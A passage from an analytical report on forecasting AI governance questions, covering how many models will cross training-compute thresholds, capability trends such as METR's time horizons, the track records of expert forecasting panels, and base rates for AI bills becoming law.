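Kumar and Manning's ranges contain 90% of their simulations, whereas Epoch AI's run from a scenario in which spending stalls after disappointing progress to one in which investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. Epoch AI doesn't state a probability for its ranges. The two forecasts for the end of 2026 are close, but that is weak confirmation, because both teams used Epoch AI's database of notable models and any errors in it would affect both forecasts.

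Kumar and Manning checked their model against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell inside the 90% interval. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so they were not testing it on held-out data. Epoch AI ran a harder test by fitting a simplified version to data through 2022 and forecasting the number of new models in 2024. The forecasts were off by 5 models on average across four thresholds, and by 8.5 when the version was fitted only to data through 2019.

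Early counts fit the forecasts for 10²⁵ better than those for 10²⁶. In June 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10²⁵ and couldn't rule out another 22. Developers had announced about two models above 10²⁵ a month during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. At that pace, the count would have reached about 45 by the end of 2025, which was Kumar and Manning's median. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts estimated only a few models were above 10²⁶. The forecasts of 7 and 10 for the end of that year therefore look a little high, although a count as low as 3 would still be inside Kumar and Manning's interval.

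The forecasts for the end of 2026 can soon be checked, but the latest full public count appears to be from June 2025. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would be the natural way to settle forecasts about the 10²⁵ threshold.

### How older extrapolations did

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Epoch AI later estimated four- to fivefold growth a year. The table starts from GPT-3 (about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020) and uses each rate to forecast the largest run in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

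| Growth per year | Forecast (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10²³ | 70 times too low |
| 4-fold | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| 5-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 times too high |
| 11.5-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 13 times too high |

The middle rows benefit from hindsight because Epoch AI estimated the growth rate from data that included GPT-4. Data from before GPT-3 alone give a rate of 3.2-fold for notable models and 6.9-fold for the ten largest. Forecasts based on these rates are too low and too high, respectively, by a factor of about three. Both are still far better than a no-change forecast.

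OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing system that used most of its compute to simulate games. Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor out of its preferred fit because they distort the trend. Even without them, growth at the frontier slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early projects were small compared with the chips available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Language models similarly grew faster until they caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020.

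The slower trend has held up well since then. Epoch AI extended a fourfold growth rate to predict that the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. The first model to do so, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might match human abilities, known as Bio Anchors, combined several forecasts, including spending on training, the price of computation, and algorithmic progress, meaning how much less computation a given result takes each year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these forecasts with later data. Cotra came close on spending and price, but she forecast algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, and the actual figure was 200%, a tripling.

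Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by its efficiency) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and smaller errors in the same direction, such as ignoring longer training runs, account for the rest.

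Cotra's main source was a paper that found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She used a lower rate, partly because she expected slower progress on a broad ability than on a narrow benchmark. Her adjustment made the forecast worse, but 68% would also have been much too low. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had written that she had researched the rate of efficiency gains less than any other input. Her central date for human-level AI was in the 2050s, while Davidson's model gives 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's numbers.

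Algorithmic progress also weakens a fixed threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a developer in 2028 could match a 2025 model that took 10²⁶ FLOP with about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold. Estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so it is hard to forecast how many capable models will fall below a threshold and go uncounted.

### What could break the trend

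The nine-month limit on training runs exists because a company that trains for too long ends up with a model built on outdated methods and chips. Developers could reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. A panel that included people who plan training runs should anticipate a slowdown in that growth earlier than a trend line would show it, because the slowdown appears in the data only after the models come out.

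Chip supply is a harder limit. Leaving aside longer runs, training compute has grown about 3.6-fold a year, and that growth has had to come from the chips used for each run. The computing power of new chips grows only 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total grows at that rate too, the largest run's share of it rises about 1.4-fold a year. Once runs stop getting longer, that share would have to double every year to keep up the fivefold pace. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together held 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they have room to increase their share, but not to double it many times.

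Spending is still growing fast enough to support some of this. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI's researchers judged that their first scenarios for 2030 implied too much electricity use, so they cut the cost of the largest cluster in the middle scenario from about $300 billion to $200 billion. Training would still take about 50 gigawatts, roughly half of what they expected all AI data centers to have. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a panel that studies permits and building sites has good information about the next two years and much less about later ones.

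The share of compute that goes into training is harder to extrapolate because there is no agreed record of it. Kumar and Manning used 40% for 2025, while another Epoch AI model used 90% for 2024, falling to 70% in 2028. Companies also have more and more reason to use their chips to serve customers, since demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A panel could forecast the training share better than a trend line, provided its members know how companies allocate their chips. Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff to forecast cluster spending and the number of models near the frontier, and the averages roughly matched its scenarios, but colleagues who work from the same data probably make many of the same mistakes.

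A shift toward reinforcement learning after pretraining (the initial training run) also changes what counts as a model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. EU guidelines, as Epoch AI reads them, treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original compute. If a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the EU would count two models, both above its threshold. California adds the two amounts, so the finished model would cross 10²⁶ FLOP even though neither stage does alone.

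### Companies that stop publishing figures

Leading developers now publish fewer details about training, so outsiders have to estimate many of the figures. Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 estimates on its list as high-precision, and ten as speculative. For some models, its researchers estimate compute from benchmark scores, based on how the two are related in models whose compute is known. In tests on known cases, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, and two models that had used less than 10²⁵ FLOP were estimated to have used more. Epoch AI's database allows for errors of up to 30-fold in speculative entries, so a model with a speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP could have used anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷.

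Secrecy can also make growth in training compute appear to slow. A summary of Epoch AI's findings still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, barely above Grok-3's 4.6 × 10²⁶. Fivefold annual growth from Grok-3 would have put the largest run near 6 × 10²⁷ by September 2026. The summary may be out of date, since it also names as the largest a data center that others have overtaken. If it is current, either growth has slowed or companies have trained much larger models without publishing enough for anyone to estimate their size. Extending the published series can't show which explanation is right, though a panel could weigh leaks, chip purchases and the companies' motives for secrecy. The Commission is better placed to tell, because providers have to notify it.

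The European Commission can change the threshold itself without new legislation, and according to its website the figure is under review. The trend can't be used to predict whether the threshold will change. Suppose a panel puts a 40% chance on a rise to 10²⁶ by the end of 2027. On Kumar and Manning's medians, the unit would then have a 40% chance of facing 47 models and a 60% chance of facing 117. Neither outcome is close to the average of 89, so the unit would do better to hire for 47 and arrange in advance for the extra staff it would need for 117.

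## AI capability milestones

Lawmakers write thresholds in FLOP because compute is easy to count, but they worry about what the models can do. Some capability forecasts extend an ongoing series of measurements, such as the best score on a fixed test. Others predict when AI will reach a named milestone, such as doing any office job as well as a skilled person. Such a milestone has no past values to extend, and two people who expect it in 2035 may mean quite different things by it.

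Forecasters often get from the score to the date by picking a level that seems to amount to the achievement and working out when the trend will reach it. If the quantity doubles every *D* months, the wait in months is:

*D* × log₂(target ÷ current value)

An error in *D* shifts the forecast date by the size of the error times the number of doublings remaining. The threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP was a little over four doublings above Grok 4, which kept the range of dates narrow. Capability targets tend to be much further off. When a target is eleven doublings away, misjudging *D* by one month moves the date by eleven months, even if the forecaster has chosen the right capability level.

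### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the model six times on each task, then fits a curve for the chance *p* that the model completes a task that takes people time *t*:

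*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*)

*H* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

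In March 2025 the best AI model's time horizon was about one hour, and the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend 20 months, or 2.9 doublings, to November 2026 gives about seven hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 3.7, compared with a factor of 27 for a no-change forecast.

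Starting from one hour in March 2025, the choice of doubling time makes this much difference:

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Reaches a work-month (167 hours) | Reaches a work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours | July 2029 | August 2031 |
| 4 months | 32 hours | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| 3.6 months | 47 hours | June 2027 | July 2028 |

The old trend had started to look slow well before November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of about five hours in November 2025, compared with 2.2 hours on the seven-month doubling trend.

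The one-hour and 27-hour measurements are only roughly comparable, because METR changed the tasks in between. The old set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours. On those tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months after that, it would have been near 70 hours by November. The simplest explanation for the lower figure of 27 hours is that the new tasks are harder for models than old tasks of the same human length, although the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

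Time-horizon estimates depend on the task set and the curve fitted to the results. *WeirdML Time Horizons* puts Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, three times METR's figure, on machine-learning tasks for which a language model estimated the human completion times. Its doubling time of 4.8 months is much closer to METR's recent estimates. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to the formula above lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

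A reanalysis of METR's data separates error in the time horizons from error in their doubling time. The original method treats the human task times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in them and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves every future date by about four months, whereas an error in the doubling time has a larger effect on more distant dates. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which brings the date for a target eleven doublings away forward by about a year.

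Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others, either because of the tasks involved or because of how AI handles them. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A forecaster who knew this in March 2025 would have had good reason to expect growth to slow, since the models had just passed the easy range, but growth sped up.

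Forecasters of the series ran into the same measurement problem. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR, forecast a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend gave a bit less than 20, and she adjusted upward in case growth had accelerated. After Opus 4.6 came out, she raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Neither forecast can really be scored, because both concerned tasks like those in the old set, which can't measure horizons that long. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the first forecast and far below the second, but it doesn't settle which was better. Cotra also doubted that the measure would mean much for tasks of several weeks, which people usually split among a team.

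### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has put questions about AI to a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel's 339 experts as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part.

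For a quantity such as a test score, each panelist gives a central forecast and a 25th and 75th percentile, and the headline number is the median of the central forecasts. When panelists have to divide 100% among several options, the institute reports averages, because medians might not add up to 100%. The headline median doesn't show the variation in the answers, about half of which comes from panelists' own uncertainty and half from disagreement among them.

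One early question concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems in mathematics of which only one had been solved by 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81%, and another quarter gave one below 30%.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

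The 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16. Forecasts above 81% score under 0.04, and those below 30% score at least 0.49. The median was on the right side of 50%, but its implied timing was poor. A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is about 6% a year, and two problems were solved within roughly the first year.

Panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 remark by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts tended to ignore the remark or discount it as corporate talk. OpenAI reached the milestone first, so the optimists were partly lucky in relying on the remark, but a company's knowledge of its own unpublished work was better evidence than the skeptics assumed.

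LEAP's forecasts for coding were also too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The percentages make the miss look larger than it was because, as a commenter pointed out, the test had only 15 such problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

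The panel's next forecast of METR's series became outdated almost as quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, covers a survey that opened on April 20. At that time, the best 80% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five) was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR estimated the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

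The panelists' median forecast of 3.4 hours matches the older trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months, though they may not have calculated it that way. With 8.4 months left in the year, that trend would have raised a 1.5-hour horizon to about 3.4 hours. METR's more recent estimate of a 131-day doubling time would have given 5.8 hours.

On a longer-range question, experts and superforecasters predicted slower progress than even a seven-month doubling time implies. The median expert expected a model to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Starting from 1.5 hours, seven-month doublings would reach eight hours in September 2027. Together, the expert medians on the shorter- and longer-range questions imply that the horizon would more than double in eight months and then take at least three years to more than double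 again.

Panelists in the same survey also forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates assume that such a system arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the experts' 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives an unconditional chance of about 40% by that year. Since the first survey, panelists had also raised their estimates of the overall impact AI will have by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

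That question resolves on whether more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists, not on an outside event. A similar design had already caused confusion. In 2025 the panel forecast what share of its members would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the average would also be 23% if every panelist were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and then there would be no chance of a majority. The institute revised its report after critics explained this.

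### Other scorecards

Surveys of AI researchers can pool thousands of forecasts, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had found in 2022. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The two milestones should be nearly equivalent, so a planner can't take either date at face value. Researchers in the 2016 survey in the series expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so by about 2023.

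A yearly survey by the AI Digest website offers a cleaner test because it asks only about the months ahead. In early 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected very rapid progress, forecast that year's results. Epoch AI compared their medians with what happened:

| Test | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
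| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the forecasts missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 40, or by 30 if it started from the higher scores that OpenAI's o3 model set while the survey was being prepared. The forecasts missed by the most on Cybench, where some respondents had not extended the existing trend and many thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

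The group did worse outside the tests. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, and they reached $30.4 billion. It expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risk in several areas. OpenAI raised its ratings in the three areas it kept rating, for which the median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% for each.

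AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described month by month how AI might go from coding assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its writers have since graded it against events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures:

- **Software repairs.** The scenario had the best SWE-Bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
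- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion.
- **Company value.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.
- **Time horizons.** Progress was at 66% of the pace on the graph that accompanied the scenario. The graph contained an error, though, and against a corrected version of the underlying model progress was at 104%.

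Weighting the 15 predictions equally gives an overall figure of 75%, but seven of them are about compute, so the project averages over categories instead. At 65% of its original speed, the scenario would go from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, rather than in 2027.

The scenario looks worse on a later test. On its central path, the 80% horizon would reach about three work-weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In November the best 50% horizon on METR's new tasks was 27 hours, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. LEAP's experts had expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, so the two forecasts differed by a factor of 35.

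### Do panels expect too little?

Broad panels have mostly underestimated AI progress. Participants in the 2022 tournament did so on all three language-model tests, and LEAP's median forecast was too slow on mathematics, coding and time horizons. People inside the field have often made the opposite mistake. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found that this had not happened by September. AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies by late 2026, so the forecast was early rather than absurd.

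In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. The newly released GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record is hard to interpret without a probability for each prediction.

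Raising every panel forecast by a fixed amount would be a crude correction, since it would have helped LEAP but worsened the AI Digest group's SWE-Bench forecast. It seems better to calculate the trend alongside the panel's median and, where the two differ, ask the panelists why they expect the trend to change. They may have a good reason to forecast below the trend, such as expecting compute growth to slow around 2027. LEAP's eight-hour forecast needed a reason like this because it implied a sharp slowdown starting within months.

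Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores don't settle when AI will reach a milestone such as AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate on the 2025 questions. The two groups can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about what high scores imply. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027 and whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who argues that AGI is decades away. A major source of their disagreement is how well benchmarks track progress toward AGI.

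Some recent evidence supports Erdil's side. METR's new tasks include some that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR-style horizons with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google.

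The 80% standard may exaggerate that gap. Some real assignments are impossible to finish as written, and if these make up more than a fifth of the total, no model can reach 80%. Even so, LEAP's definition of AGI covers nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, including those without a checkable answer. If models keep lagging on such work, a trend line through checkable tasks will predict AGI too early, even when it forecasts the next test score well.

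## Passage of AI laws

Counting past cases should work at least as well for forecasting the passage of AI laws as for any other question in AI governance. Whether a bill became law by a certain date is easier to settle than whether AI has reached a milestone such as AGI, and American state legislatures consider more than a thousand AI bills a year. Yet the organizations that count these bills disagree about how often they passed in 2025, with rates from 9% to 21%.

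### One year, several passage rates

The 12% rate in the earlier examples comes from *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a company that tracks bills for clients. MultiState defines AI bills broadly. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, its list of AI bills includes task forces, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition.

Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, got 21% from a Vanderbilt University database. They also cite a much shorter list from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which covers only bills that apply to private companies in general. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) is also limited to bills that affect industry.

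| Source | Bills it covers | Became law | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything related to AI, full year | 144 of 1,208 | 12% |
| Vanderbilt | All AI bills, to August 11 | 219 of 1,065 | 21% |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills affecting industry, to September | about 19 of 210 | 9% |
| IAPP | General rules for private companies, to July | 6 of 56 | 11% |

Vanderbilt's database held fewer bills than MultiState's but 50% more laws, even though its figures stop in August, so the two lists must contain quite different bills. Vanderbilt's list may include more measures that mention AI only in passing, such as state budgets, which legislatures have to pass.

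The two lists of industry bills give similar rates, but the IAPP's list is too short to confirm the other's rate, since 6 of 56 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 22%. For a company that wants to know whether a new mandate will pass, about 10% is still a better starting point than 21%, because only 28 of MultiState's 144 laws put specific duties on private developers or users of AI. Another 49 either required nothing or applied only to government agencies, and 67 dealt with deepfakes.

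The state where a bill is introduced matters at least as much. Winters and Weiland report that 448 of Vanderbilt's bills and 136 of its laws came from states that Trump won in 2024, a passage rate of 30%, compared with 13% in the other states. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) counted 76 New York bills in the five most common topic areas, few of which became law, while Texas enacted over a quarter of its 41.

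Rates by topic vary even more. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, a Brookings Institution study (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), sorted 386 bills from 2025 into three themes. Of the 114 bills on responsible governance, which mostly set up institutions and oversight, 44 (38.6%) had passed by October 20. The rate for bills on transparency and trust was 15.5%.

These rates depend heavily on the outcome of the unfinished bills. Of the governance bills, 64 were still active and six had failed, so 88% of the finished ones had passed. Of the transparency bills, 80% were active, 15.5% had passed and 4.5% had failed, so about 78% of the finished ones had passed. The final rates will probably fall between these figures and the shares of all bills that had passed. MultiState notes that 23 of the 44 states starting the second year of a two-year session in 2026 let bills carry over,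 so some of the active bills could still have passed.

The topic labels are also unreliable. An earlier Brookings study found that bills against nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material were the most numerous kind, and that none had become law. In MultiState's data, this kind is the most successful, with 67 deepfake laws. A forecaster assessing a new deepfake bill could therefore start from a base rate of 0% or from one of the highest available. Reading a few dozen of the bills would show which source is right, and would be a better use of an hour than refining either rate.

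### Congress, and bills inside other bills

Congress passes a far smaller share of its bills than the states do. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) uses records that originate with the Library of Congress and cover every House and Senate bill from 2001 to 2015. Of 68,863 bills, 2,513 (3.6%) became law. The rate had fallen to under 2% by the Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024, which produced 274 public laws from more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions.

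AI bills pass about as rarely as other federal bills. A 2025 study by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin covered 150 federal AI bills introduced since 2017. Three passed (2%), none of them about AI safety. Another 89 stalled in committee and 26 saw no action. The study reports that 4.23% of the bills reached a final outcome, meaning that Congress either passed or rejected them, but its own counts (three passed, one rejected) give 2.7%. With so few successes, the true passage rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%, so the record gives no reason to treat AI bills differently from other federal bills.

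These counts follow bill numbers, whereas a planner cares about what the law says. Congress often enacts a proposal by putting its text into another bill. Nay gives two examples of bills that changed completely on the way:

- H.R. 3590 began as a short bill on housing taxes for service members and became the 906-page Affordable Care Act.
- H.R. 34 began as a tsunami-warning bill of about 30 pages and became the 312-page 21st Century Cures Act.

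In both cases the count includes a success for a bill whose original subject had little to do with the law it became. The opposite error is more common in AI policy. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which set up a federal program for AI research, became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill. The bill that first proposed it, H.R. 6216, counts as a failure.

A few such cases can change a low rate a great deal. If Congress had enacted the main text of six more of the 150 AI bills inside larger ones, the rate would be 6% instead of 2%. State proposals can also return as ballot initiatives. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that backers of a California bill on children's use of chatbots took this route after Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2025.

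Anyone writing a forecasting question therefore has to decide which routes count. One Metaculus question for 2026, which readers discussed on Astral Codex Ten, asked whether the US would enact "an AI safety federal statute or executive order". Including executive orders makes this a very different question, because a president can sign one without Congress and the 2% rate for bills doesn't apply to them.

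### Last year's rate as a forecast

A passage rate is useful for planning only if it stays about the same from year to year. In March 2026, MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) counted 1,561 AI bills in 45 states. At the 2025 rate of 11.9%, about 186 of them would become law. If the rate were fixed and the bills independent, the total would probably fall between about 161 and 211.

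The same method can be tested on 2025, when the outcome is known. MultiState counted 99 laws from 634 bills in 2024, a rate of 15.6%. Applied to the 1,208 bills of 2025, that rate forecasts 189 laws. The actual number was 144, and chance would not explain an error of 45. The base rate did no better than assuming no change from 2024, which would have given a forecast of 99 laws, 45 too low.

The forecast failed because the number of bills grew by 90% but the number of laws by only 45%. Legislatures have limited time, and a surge of interest probably produces many bills that nobody expects to pass. If laws again grew half as fast as bills, the forecast for 2026 would be about 165 instead of 186.

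Neither number can be scored cleanly yet, because the near-complete total for 2026 comes from a different counter. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) reported on November 25 that the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) had counted 1,539 bills and 280 laws, a rate of 18%. Taken at face value, this makes 186 far too low, but the NCSL's list is very different from MultiState's. On March 20, MultiState's tracker had 1,561 bills and the NCSL's had just over 800, according to *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (Free State Foundation, 2026). UC Davis researchers found that nearly 400 of the 1,500 bills in an earlier version of the NCSL database had nothing to do with AI (UC Davis, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*).

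New York University's Center on Technology Policy offers a fairer comparison because it applied the same definition in both years. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws by July 1, against 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025. A forecast of 186 laws on MultiState's list implies 29% growth, which would bring NYU's count to about 205. To reach that total, states would have had to enact 96 laws in the second half of 2026, two and a half times as many as in the second half of 2025.

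California added to the total late in the year. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, wrote in mid-September that Governor Newsom had signed several AI bills and had others on his desk. But one state was unlikely to pass most of the laws still needed to reach 186, so that figure was probably too high.

People who followed the politics had a reason to expect fewer states to pass AI laws in 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws and told officials to explore withholding broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". By July 2026 only 29 states had enacted an AI law that year, compared with 39 a year earlier. Babwah Brennen thinks the federal pressure may have reduced the number. But the states that held back were not obviously different from the others in party control, and they did not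 have much more broadband money at stake on average if California is counted among the states that act.

### What prediction models add

Within a given year, some bills are much more likely to pass than others, and statistical models are used to estimate each bill's chances. Nay's model is the most thoroughly tested. Nay trained it on earlier Congresses, used it to predict whether each bill in the next one would become law, and did this for seven Congresses.

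The model uses a bill's context and its text. The context includes the sponsor's party and seniority, the number of cosponsors and the month of introduction. For the text, Nay trained one language model on bills that had become law and another on bills that had failed. The program scores each sentence of a new bill with both language models, uses Bayes' rule to combine the scores with the past passage rate, and averages the resulting probabilities over the whole bill. The table shows Brier scores.

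| Forecast based on | When introduced | With the latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Past passage rate in the same chamber | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Text only | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Context only | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Text and context | 0.029 | 0.021 |

On the day of introduction, the full model reduced the error of the plain rate by about 17%, while the text alone gave no improvement. With the latest version of each bill, the full model reduced the error by 40%. A model that used only the titles did worse than the plain rate, with an error of 0.047 on introduction.

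Part of the later gain comes from knowing that the bill has advanced. Nay notes that 87% of bill texts never change, because those bills go no further, so a changed text means that somebody in Congress is working on the bill. This helps a forecaster, but a reader of the news would know it too.

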